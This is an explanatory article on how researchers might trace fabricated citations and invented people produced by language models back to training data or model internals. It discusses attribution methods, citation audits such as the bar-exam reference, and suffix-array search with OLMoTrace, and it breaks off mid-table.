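# Tracing invented people and sources back to training data

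## What tracing a fabrication would mean

A fabricated reference is a citation, produced by a language model, to a work that does not exist. An invented person is someone a model names and presents in some role, such as historian or clinic director, but who does not exist in that role. Both can look ordinary, with a surname that real people have, a journal that exists, or a title much like others in its subject. The parts of a fabrication might come from particular documents in the model's training data, or the fabrication might have no particular source.

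### How a language model arrives at a reference

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are short units of text such as a single character, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average size of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

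A neural network produces the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as layers of connected processing units, with "weights" that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, news articles, code, forum threads and other documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or more than four trillion words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The institute released the data from every stage, so anyone can look for the source of an output. But as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the major developers keep their training data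 secret, and the weights hold no links back to the documents.

Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, preference data (pairs of answers, one marked better and the other worse) and rewards for desirable outputs. The marking doesn't require a human reader. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs, and that in 125,000 of them the answer written by a large model is automatically marked better than the one written by a much smaller model. Marking answers this way doesn't involve directly checking whether a cited paper exists.

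Consider what happens when a user asks such a model for a paper on some narrow subject. Write *x* for the request and *y₁, …, yₙ* for the tokens of the reply. The model's probability for the whole reply is a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the finished reference exists. The form of a reference is far easier to predict than its content. After an opening such as "See the article by", a surname is nearly certain to follow, but the probability of any particular surname may be small. Suppose the model treats 50 author names, 200 titles, 20 journals and 10 years as plausible for the subject. These combine into two million possible references, while the real literature on the subject may contain a few hundred. Unless the model has learned one real reference well, choosing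 each part by its plausibility will almost always produce a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, argues that generating text token by token lets errors snowball, because the model always continues genuine text in training but continues its own output in use, so one wrong token becomes context for the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), argues that the more basic cause is fitting a model to the distribution of text at all. A model that only repeated true training documents, or always answered "I don't know", would make no errors but would be a poor model of language. A model that generalises beyond its documents has to give some probability to statements it has never met, and some of those are false, even if every training document was true. The two accounts are compatible. Snowballing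 explains why a model that gets the first author wrong goes on to produce a title that suits that author, and the argument from generalisation explains why a model would still get some references wrong if it composed each one in a single step.

Invented people can also come from a model's training on fiction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who must portray many kinds of characters, because its training text includes stories as well as reports. A made-up name is the correct continuation in a novel, so pretraining teaches the model to supply names for people who do not exist. This becomes a problem when a user takes an invented name for a real one.

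### Three meanings of "tracing"

Researchers use the word "attribution" for quite different operations, a problem Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) raise in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They separate finding a source that supports an output from finding a source that shaped it. Searching for support is mostly irrelevant to fabrications, because a reference that a document truly confirmed would not be fabricated. Researchers can still search for text with the same words, for causes in the training data, and for causes inside the model.

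Text matching searches the training text for the words of an output. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built for an earlier generation of Olmo models, finds verbatim matches for stretches of a reply. Its makers warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. Looser forms of matching have the same limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the label "Similarity not causation" for retrieving the training examples that a model represents most like its output.

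A causal claim about documents needs a comparison between two models. Let *D* be the training data, *A* the training procedure and *d* one document. The effect of *d* on an output *y* is then

$$\Delta(d)=\log p_{A(D)}(y \mid x)-\log p_{A(D\setminus\{d\})}(y \mid x)$$

that is, how much less probable *y* becomes if developers drop *d* and train again. Training involves chance, so a single pair of models is not enough. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore define a document's effect through averages: train many models on random subsets of the data, and compare those whose subset contained the document with those whose subset did not. Nobody can afford this for trillions of tokens, which is why researchers turn to influence functions, formulas that estimate the change without retraining.

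Dropping one document at a time can also miss the influence of duplicated information, which matters a good deal for names. If two pages carry the same record, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both removes the record. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a failure to capture interactions between data points. A score near zero can mean that a document contributed nothing, or that another document contains the same information.

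Internal tracing identifies which parts of the network computed the output, without examining the training documents. Researchers alter a component, such as a neuron, a layer or a small subnetwork, and measure how the output changes. They have to discover the mechanisms because nobody wrote them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own ways of solving problems during training, and that these are embedded in the billions of calculations behind each word they write. The resulting description of a mechanism might include known-entity features, which are internal directions that become active when the model recognises a name.

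A toy example shows how much the three can differ. A user asks for an expert on the history of tide gauges, and the model replies with "Dr Miriam Oakhurst, a coastal engineer". No such engineer exists.

- Text matching finds "Miriam Oakhurst" in two training documents, the results of a village flower show and an old school newsletter.
- Retraining without those two documents leaves the reply exactly as probable as before. Both halves of the name occur in plenty of other places, and as the 2021 work by Zhang and colleagues points out, removing one instance of something common has only a minor effect. What would change the reply is the loss of forty thousand university staff pages, on which a title, a first name and an English-sounding surname come before a job in engineering. Not one of them contains the name Miriam Oakhurst.
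- Internal tracing returns no document. It finds components that register a request for a person, others that raise the probability of tokens common in the names of British academics, and a weak response from whatever would normally hold back an answer about an unfamiliar name.

"Where does Miriam Oakhurst come from?" thus has three correct answers, and someone who ran only the text search would blame the flower show.

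### Four candidate origins

Suppose all three kinds of evidence were available. A fabrication could still have come about in at least four ways, which predict different things.

Distorted recall is an imperfect copy of one real record. For example, a 2009 article by Lindqvist and Moe comes out as a 2011 article by Lindqvist and Moen. Evidence for distorted recall would be a single training record that matches the output in several fields, preferably unusual ones, and whose removal (in all its copies) makes the output much less probable. Repeated requests should also keep producing references close to that record. Distorted recall is a poor explanation if the closest real record shares only a common surname and a popular journal with the output, or if ten requests give ten unrelated references.

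In recombination, each part of a fabrication comes from an identifiable real record, but the parts never occurred together. If a fabricated citation was produced this way, removing the record that supplied the author from the training data should change the author and leave the title mostly unchanged, and removing the record that supplied the title should do the reverse. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a related test for model outputs in general. If a model spliced together sequences from its training data, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the output, whereas influence from passages that share only an abstract theme would suggest that the model had learned something more general. If a part has thousands of equally good sources and none of them matters by itself, that is evidence against recombination.

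Pattern completion does not depend on any particular record. The output follows regularities, such as which surnames go with which first names, how hydrology titles are worded, and which journals publish on harbours. If a fabrication arose this way, influence should be spread thinly over very many documents, and its parts should shift smoothly with the request, so that a question about Norwegian harbours brings Norwegian surnames. A well-formed title that occurs nowhere in the training text is also good evidence of pattern completion. A rare and specific detail that no regularity would predict would be evidence against it. Even a perfect match with a real record does not rule out pattern completion, though. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reciting heavily duplicated text from reconstructing predictable text, and notes that a model can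 reproduce a predictable sequence perfectly even if the sequence was not in its training data. The paper's examples are simple repeating and counting sequences, but volume numbers and running issue dates are somewhat similar.

Much of the case for the third candidate, pattern completion, is a failure to find a source. A failed search supports it only if the search covered all the training data and could have found a source if one were there.

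A learned default is a name or phrase that post-training has made the model's habitual choice. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, look for one by counting character names in model-written stories and comparing the counts with those for published novels, web text and post-training data. A default should be much more frequent in the model's output than in human-written text, appear in responses to unrelated requests, and be rarer in the same model's output before post-training. If the pretrained model already produces the name just as often, post-training did not cause the habit.

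These origins can mix within one output. A reference may have a recalled journal, a title completed from patterns and a default first name, so judging each field separately is usually safer than judging the whole reference.

### Why real parts prove little

A fabricated reference often has an author with a real surname, a real journal and a title whose every word occurs in real titles. These matches don't show that the model combined parts of existing works, because pattern completion would produce them too.

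This is easiest to see with odds. Let *E* be the observation that every part occurs somewhere in the training text, *R* recombination and *C* pattern completion. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)}=\frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid C)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(C)}$$

Recombination guarantees *E*, so *P(E | R)* is 1. But a model that follows general patterns will also mostly produce common surnames, stock title words and well-known journals, which occur in many documents. If it does so 95 per cent of the time, observing *E* multiplies the odds in favour of recombination by only 1.05.

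The size of the training text makes matters worse. The collection behind one of the models that OLMoTrace covers holds 4.6 trillion tokens. Take a name of three tokens, each of which makes up one ten-thousandth of the text. If tokens fell independently, the name would appear at any given position with probability 10⁻¹², and so between four and five times in the collection by luck alone. First names and surnames attract each other, so the real count would probably be higher. Even the complete name of an invented person may therefore have matches that mean nothing. (Cut the pieces finely enough and the claim becomes empty: every output consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so at that level everything a model writes is a recombination.)

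Longer and rarer matches are stronger evidence, because chance would essentially never produce a particular twelve-token title. OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each matching stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. Stock phrases can still pass this filter, since their words occur together far more often than they would if they were independent. A long, unusual match is a reason to look for a source, but only the removal test can establish that the source mattered.

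### What depends on the origin

Tracing a fabrication matters most obviously for assigning credit. In their 2025 position paper, Zhang and colleagues note that attributing outputs to training data is also called data valuation, because it can help price the data that vendors supply. If a fabricated reference is a garbled reference to one scholar's article, that scholar has lost a citation and has some claim to it. If it came from patterns across a million bibliographies, no one scholar has such a claim, and paying the owner of the nearest text match would be arbitrary.

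When a model makes a false claim about a real person, the claim's origin determines what that person can ask for. Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, with three different universities and dates from 2002 to 2007. All the titles and dates were wrong, so each answer credited him with a work he did not write. Someone in his position might invoke the right to be forgotten under data protection law, although Hohensinner and colleagues find no general method for erasing wrongly absorbed data from a trained model. If the false claim came from a record about the person, there is at least something to erase. If the model filled a gap with something plausible, there is no such record, and deleting the true ones might well widen the gap.

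Prevention also depends on the cause. A developer could treat a learned default by changing the preference data, and distorted recall by giving the model a better copy of the record or letting it look the record up. For pattern completion, the developer has to get the model to withhold a name or title while answering if it has no record to draw on. There is no faulty document to remove, and the same ability lets the model write new sentences.

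## What fabricated references are made of

Published papers now contain enough fabricated references that anyone can pick one and look up each field. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They used software to extract about 740,000 citations and compare titles with bibliographic databases, then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with unmatched titles. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such paper, or if the closest paper differed in at least two key attributes, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers. They found 295 papers with at least one such reference, 275 of them from 2025, and they print one example from each.

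### One reference, field by field

One example of a fabricated reference comes from an industry paper at EMNLP 2025. The reference lists "Juho Kim et al." as the author, 2023 as the year, and that year's conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) as the venue. The title is "Does gpt-4 pass the bar exam?", and the subtitle describes a case study of "the performance of large language models on legal multiple choice questions".

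A real researcher named Juho Kim works in roughly the right field. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this Kim, who is at KAIST, a Korean university, as *Juho Kim 0001*. Several of Kim's 2023 papers are about evaluating language models, and one from 2024 appeared at NAACL itself. But none from 2023 to 2025 is about the bar exam, and Kim is not the first author of any of the 2023 papers. dblp also lists other people called Juho Kim, so the name in the reference may belong to one of them, or to nobody in particular.

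The closest real title is *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, published in a journal in 2024. The paper was already out in March 2023, when the first author's university announced it in Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). An earlier paper, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), tested GPT-3.5 on the exam's multiple-choice section, which is also the subject of the invented subtitle. Someone asked to make up a title on this subject could easily write the same thing without having read either paper, because the GPT-4 result was widely known and multiple-choice questions are a common way to test language models. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model took GPT-4 from one paper and the multiple-choice questions from the other.

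The venue is more informative, because there was no NAACL conference in 2023. NAACL's own list, *Conferences*, goes straight from 2022 to 2024, so no correct record of a paper could have supplied this field. If a model wrote it, the most likely explanation is that it completed a pattern, giving the proceedings the same year that already appeared before the title. The rest of the venue is the standard name of a real conference.

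The same pattern is even clearer in identifiers elsewhere in the list. arXiv, the preprint server, gives each paper a number made of the year, the month and a running count. At least nine of the printed examples have a running count of 12345. A real paper can have that count, but arXiv receives thousands of papers a month, so even one such paper would be unlikely to appear by chance among 295 references.

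There is only weak evidence that the bar exam reference is a distorted recollection of a single real record. Katz and colleagues' paper matches it in subject and, in its first version, in year, but not in author or venue, and the subject was popular. Recombination and pattern completion both remain possible, and we can't distinguish between those two by looking up the fields.

A language model may not have written this reference. Sakai and colleagues warn that writers can pick up false entries from Google Scholar or reference managers. They found a Google Scholar entry for a non-existent ACL 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers cite. One reference in their list has the title "Your paper title here", which looks more like an unfilled template than a model's invention.

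### Scoring the resemblance to real papers

Researchers can be certain that references come from a model only if they ask the model for them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, traces this line of work to Walters and Wilder (2023), who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They judged 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's to be entirely fabricated. They also found that fabricated references often combined real author names with made-up titles, as the bar exam reference does.

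Naser repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with ten models and 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing. Most of the models were small or mid-tier, and none had web search. Naser asked for at least eight papers on a topic, either influential or recent, and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. In another set of prompts, the model chose papers from a supplied list. Naser's software extracted 69,557 citations from the answers and looked each one up in the databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

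In a control condition, the prompts told the models not to cite anything, and the models produced no citations. This shows mainly that the models followed instructions, though Naser concludes from it that models fabricate references only because users ask for them.

The lookup gives each pair of a citation *c* and a database record *r* a score from 0 to 100:

$$S(c,r)=100\,\bigl[\,0.6\,J(c,r)+0.2\,A(c,r)+0.2\,Y(c,r)\,\bigr]$$

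*A* measures the overlap in authors' surnames, with allowance for citations that give only the first author or two, and *Y* measures agreement in year. *J* is the Jaccard similarity of the titles, which is the number of distinct words the titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Word order doesn't affect *J*, and all words have equal weight, so "the" counts as much as "seismic". The venue is not part of the score.

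A citation whose best score is 80 or more is "confirmed". This left 29,028 citations unconfirmed, or 42 per cent, with rates for individual models from 11.4 to 56.8 per cent. Naser sorted these by their best score:

| Best score | Naser's label | Share of unconfirmed citations | Share without "probable real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | probable real | 58.3% | – |
| 50–64 | near miss (corrupted version of a real title) | 31% | 74% |
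| 30–49 | distant chimera (loosely inspired by real work) | 4.7% | 11% |
| below 30 | fabrication (no detectable resemblance) | 6.0% | 14% |

Naser concludes from the third column that fabricated references are mainly distortions rather than inventions, because models retrieve part of a real record and reconstruct the rest imperfectly.

More than half of the support for this comes from citations that are probably not fabricated. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of 75 "probable real" citations, and it classified 71 as genuine papers. Citing a genuine paper with the wrong year or a shortened title may show imperfect recall, but it isn't evidence of how models invent papers, so the last column leaves this class out. About 12,000 citations remain. Some of these are also genuine, since GPT-4.1-mini found 8 real papers in a sample of 75 from the lower classes. Near misses still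 make up about three-quarters of the remaining citations, so Naser's conclusion holds if a "near miss" is in fact a corrupted version of a real title.

The weights give reason to doubt that it does. Some possible scores follow directly from the formula:

| What the citation and the record have in common | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Whole title and year, but no authors | 80 | confirmed |
| Whole title, but neither authors nor year | 60 | near miss |
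| Authors, year and one-sixth of the title words | 50 | near miss |
| Authors and year, but no title words | 40 | distant chimera |
| Half of the title words and nothing else | 30 | distant chimera |

A citation with a real title can count as confirmed even if all its authors are invented. It can't count as a "fabrication" if the lookup finds any paper from the right year by someone with the right surname. Real and invented authors often share common surnames, so few citations were likely to be classed as fabrications.

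The full title of the bar exam reference has 19 different words. It shares four of them ("GPT-4", "the", "bar" and "exam") with Katz and colleagues' five-word title, so *J* is 4/20 and the title scores 12 points. None of the surnames match. Against the 2024 journal version the total is 12, which makes the reference a fabrication. Against a record dated 2023 the total is 32, which makes it a distant chimera. If an unrelated 2023 paper by a different Kim had a ten-word title that included "performance of large language models", the five shared words would give 12.5 points, and the surname and year could add 40. The reference would then be a near miss, a "corrupted version" of a paper that has nothing to do with the bar exam.

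When Naser asked for influential papers, 55.0 per cent of the citations were unconfirmed, and when he asked for recent ones, 74.1 per cent were. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 42 per cent, so the total must include many citations with a much lower rate. Those probably came from the prompts that supplied a list of papers. If so, some of the unconfirmed citations are imperfect copies of text in the prompt, not of anything in the model's memory.

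An average over ten models hides a difference between them. Distant chimeras made up 37 per cent of the unconfirmed citations from GPT-5-mini and 29 per cent of those from GPT-5-nano, but only 1 to 3 per cent for nearly all the others. These two models were the most accurate in the audit, with the fewest unconfirmed citations, but the ones they did produce tended to look less like real papers. Perhaps more accurate models cite partly memorised papers correctly, so their remaining errors are the ones that draw on little memorised material.

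### Why another count finds mostly invention

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined 100 fabricated references in papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ansari classified 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partial corruptions of real records. Of the other seven, four had a working identifier that leads to a different paper, two contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a title that only sounded plausible.

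A lot of the disagreement comes from how each study collected its references. Naser kept every citation that the models produced. Ansari started from references that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, had identified as probable hallucinations. Its software flagged references it could not find on the web or in databases, and its staff then confirmed them. A slightly garbled reference to a real paper is easy to find, so it would often pass such a check. Human authors had also handled the NeurIPS references and may have corrected the errors they recognised. Both steps remove mildly distorted references and leave those with no obvious original.

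The definitions differ as well. Ansari defines a total fabrication as a reference that has no overlap with any real work and whose authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented, but the examples don't meet this definition. One is an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, which is a real journal, and another cites the proceedings of ICASSP 2023, a real conference. Ansari seems to have counted references for which no single real paper stands out as the original. A human reader is arguably better at judging this than a count of shared words, because a reader won't take "large language models" in two titles as a sign that one came from the other. But only one person did the coding, and the bar exam reference could reasonably be coded in two ways. If its Juho Kim is the KAIST researcher, then under the written definitions it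 is a partial corruption, because a real author is listed on a paper he did not write. A coder who treats the name as generic would call it a total fabrication.

Ansari also reports that all 100 references failed in more than one way. This figure partly reflects the method, because the coding procedure gave each reference a primary and a secondary category, but the examples do have several wrong fields each. The partial corruptions are the best evidence in either study that distorted recall happens. One reference lists nine authors who did publish a paper together in 2020, but the title, volume, issue and page numbers are wrong. A model is very unlikely to produce the right combination of nine names from general patterns. Another reference has the correct title of a paper on testing chain-of-thought reasoning, but leaves out two authors, adds one who wasn't involved, and moves the paper from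 ICLR 2024 to EMNLP 2023.

Ansari traced one fabrication to an earlier document. A reference to "Neuralrgb-d", a paper that supposedly appeared at a 2022 computer vision conference, also occurs in the first version of a preprint about endoscopy, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from the preprint and repeated it. If so, the model accurately recalled a false record, and a text search of the training data could in principle find the preprint's false reference. But the NeurIPS authors might also have copied the reference from the preprint or from a database, or two people using similar models might have got it independently. Ansari doesn't test these alternatives.

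Neither percentage estimates how often models distort real references or how often they invent new ones. Naser's scoring tends to match almost anything to an original, and Ansari's sample was already missing many of the references with an obvious original.

### Whose names appear

The largest study avoids classifying individual references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

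Some real references fail such a search, because of typing errors or because no database covers the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline. In simplified form, the number of hallucinated references in month *t* is

$$H_t=(u_t-u_0)\,N_t$$

where *N* is the number of references, *u* the share without a match and *u₀* the share in the earlier period. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

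The estimate covers only references whose titles don't exist. A real title with the wrong authors counts as a match, so the figure is probably too low. It also rests on the assumption that nothing else pushed up the unmatched share after 2022. Papers whose wording suggests more use of language models also have more unmatched references, which supports that assumption.

Zhao and colleagues then linked the author names in arXiv references to profiles of real researchers. To avoid confusing people with the same name, they accepted a link only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2 per cent less likely to match a profile than names in comparable real references. Some of the names are therefore probably invented, but they still matched more than three-quarters as often as names in real references. The matched researchers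 had, on average, 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points.

The simplest explanation is that a model generates names according to how strongly its training text associates them with the subject. Someone with 200 papers on a topic appears in far more bibliographies than someone with three, so their name is the more probable continuation when the model has no particular paper to recall. This could also explain the skew towards men, if men outnumber women among the most-cited researchers in a field.

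However, distorted recall could produce the same skew, since prolific researchers also have more papers for a model to garble. The matching method may also contribute, because researchers who have published widely are more likely to have written on a subject close to an invented author's.

The author lists are more helpful here. In many fields the senior researcher comes last. Zhao and colleagues found that in hallucinated references, the last author was 12 percentage points less likely to have more publications or citations than the first. These references also list fewer authors. If models mostly copied one paper's author list with small errors, they would largely preserve the order. The weaker order suggests that models often choose plausible names one at a time, without reproducing the structure of a real team. For example, Juho Kim is usually the last author or close to it, but he appears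 first in the bar exam reference.

Naser also found that unconfirmed citations listed fewer authors, with an average of 1.81 names compared with 2.07 in confirmed ones. "Et al." appeared in 5 per cent of unconfirmed citations and 22 per cent of confirmed ones. Given one citation of each kind, a classifier that used only features of the citation's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name, picked out the unconfirmed one 88 per cent of the time. This result may be partly circular, because the match score that defines the groups already includes authors and year. The finding by Zhao and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since they defined their groups by title alone.

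The preference for prominent researchers also appears in valid references. Zhao and colleagues found that, in papers containing unmatched references, the valid ones leaned towards productive and highly cited authors too. This would be expected if a model uses the same associations between subjects and names both when it gets a reference right and when it makes one up.

### What a nearest match is worth

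In a large database, almost any title resembles another. For example, when only titles are compared, the fabricated bar exam reference scores 12 points for similarity to Katz and colleagues' paper. Two real papers are closer matches, with *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* scoring 26 and *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* scoring 15. Their titles are similar to Katz and colleagues' because the papers share a subject, and nobody would call either one a corrupted copy.

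Naser's typology uses the best score over every record that the search returns:

$$M(c)=\max_{r} S(c,r)$$

The maximum similarity between a made-up title and real ones can only rise as the search returns more records. To interpret it, we need to know how high it would be for citations that have no original. Zhao and colleagues have such a baseline for whether a title exists, but Naser reports none for how closely a made-up title resembles a real one.

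To test whether fabricated references come from particular records, researchers could shuffle them within a topic, giving each title the authors and year of another. If the shuffled references matched database records as closely as the originals, the agreement in author and year would come from common surnames and popular years, not from any particular record. Shuffling can't test the titles, because it leaves each one intact. To test those, researchers could ask people to write titles for imaginary papers on the same topics, or use real papers published after the databases were last updated. They could also take older papers, delete their records from the database, and compare each paper with the records that remain. The titles of these older papers are all genuine, and none is a distortion of the most similar title still in the database.

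Suppose a share *b* of these baseline titles came out as near misses. Suppose also that a share *π* of the fabricated references are distortions of real records, that these always count as near misses, and that the rest behave like the baseline. The observed share of near misses, *p*, is then

$$p=\pi+(1-\pi)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

If *p* is Naser's 74 per cent, a baseline of 10 per cent would mean that about 71 per cent of the fabricated references were distortions, and his conclusion would hold. With a baseline of 60 per cent, 35 per cent would be distortions and most of the references would be inventions. With a baseline of 74 per cent, the near misses would be no evidence of distortion. The baseline should be estimated separately for each topic, because titles in a crowded field such as language-model evaluation have many more close neighbours than titles about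 post-tensioned timber connections.

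## Searching the training text for the pieces

Databases of papers show which real works a fabricated reference resembles, but a model learns from web pages, PDFs and other text, not from database records. If a developer has published a model's training data, researchers can search it directly. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the text in advance.

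### How to search trillions of tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, sort the text with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The paper's toy string, "aabaca", has six suffixes, one for each starting letter. In alphabetical order, and counting positions from 0, they are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| aabaca | 0 |
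| abaca | 1 |
| aca | 3 |
| baca | 2 |
| ca | 4 |

The right-hand column is the suffix array. Suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other, so all the occurrences of "a" are in the first four rows, and the software can count them by finding the first and last of those rows. To find a phrase, it goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in alphabetical order, and repeats this in the remaining half. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 such steps.

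The real index, infini-gram, works with tokens instead of letters. It uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array, so 4.6 trillion tokens need about 32 terabytes of disk space. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. Infini-gram can also search for combinations, such as documents that contain both a surname and a phrase from a title.

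### From a reply to a list of documents

Someone who wants to trace a whole reply may not know which phrases to search for. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built on infini-gram, chooses them in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the reply that occurs verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching stretch. A stretch can't start or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.
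2. It keeps the stretches whose token frequencies have the lowest product. The number it keeps is 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the reply, or 23 stretches for a reply of 458 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing many of the query's rarer words. The query here is the user's request together with the reply.

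The first step would be slow if OLMoTrace looked up every stretch of the reply separately, because a reply of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 of them. Instead, for each starting position, it takes the rest of the reply and finds where that text would go in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest possible opening with the text, so one lookup per position is enough. In a test on 98 conversations, OLMoTrace took about 4.5 seconds per reply.

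The boundaries of the matches don't follow the meaning of a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a reply about the singer Celine Dion in which one match ends with "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and another starts with "performing at a young age".

OLMoTrace's matches can't cross full stops, and most citation styles put a full stop between the authors, the title and the venue. For a fabricated reference, OLMoTrace therefore can't return a single match that covers both an author and a title, which would be the best textual evidence that the model recalled a particular record. A researcher has to query infini-gram directly to look for one.

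The rarity filter also disadvantages names. A three-token name whose token frequencies multiply to 10⁻¹² ranks below a stock phrase of eight tokens that each make up one-thousandth of the text, because the phrase's token frequencies multiply to 10⁻²⁴.

Even for ordinary replies, many of the documents are off topic. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade them, after checking that its grades mostly agreed with a human's. It rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents relevant, and 55 per cent of the top five.

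### What the tool found behind false answers

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked the largest Olmo 3 model for a conference biography of himself. While working on it, the model generated the false claims that he had co-founded the company Cohere and now worked at Anthropic. Willison tried OLMoTrace on the false biography, but the documents it returned had nothing to do with him. One was a page about somebody else that matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", and another matched some words about the societal implications of technology.

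These matches suggest that the biography's wording followed a common pattern, but they don't explain the two false facts. A search for documents that mention both Willison and Cohere would be more useful. If many do, the model may have inferred a job from the association. If none do, pattern completion becomes a more likely explanation.

In another case, the search found a plausible source. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave a false knowledge cutoff of August 2023. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) traced this claim to the post-training data. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that for the next model, the developers removed synthetic examples (text written by other models) that mentioned a cutoff date. The date may therefore have been correct for the model that wrote the examples. Comparing the two OLMo models doesn't properly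 test the effect of removing the examples, because the models also differ in size and training. Neither source gives figures for how often the newer model states a false date.

Ai2's researchers told GeekWire, a technology news site, that they had traced some other false claims to documents containing the same errors. But Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, said, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause."

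None of these cases involves a fabricated reference or an invented person, but they show that text search works best when the model has repeated a specific false statement and helps little when the model has put a false fact into a standard sentence.

### When a match is more than luck

Consider again the toy example of Miriam Oakhurst, the invented expert on tide gauges, and suppose a researcher is looking for a document that connects the name with the subject. Let *D* be the number of documents in the training data and *nᵢ* the number that contain term *i*. If the terms occurred independently, the expected number of documents containing all *k* terms would be

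$$E = D\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{n_i}{D}$$

The training data of the largest OLMo 2 model contain 3.164 billion documents. If "Miriam" occurred in 2 million of them, "Oakhurst" in 300,000 and "tide gauge" in 150,000, about 190 documents would contain both words of the name by chance, usually far apart and referring to different people. These counts are made up, but infini-gram can supply real ones. The expected number of documents containing all three terms by chance is 0.009, so finding even one looks like strong evidence of a source.

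However, documents vary enormously in length, and a telephone directory or a scanned library catalogue can contain almost any combination of words. Suppose that one document in a thousand is of this kind, and that these documents make up a tenth of those containing each term. The expected numbers change a lot:

| Search | Expected by luck, all documents alike | Expected by luck, with some very long documents |
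|---|---|---|
| "Miriam" and "Oakhurst" anywhere in the document | 190 | 2,050 |
| The same, plus "tide gauge" | 0.009 | 9 |
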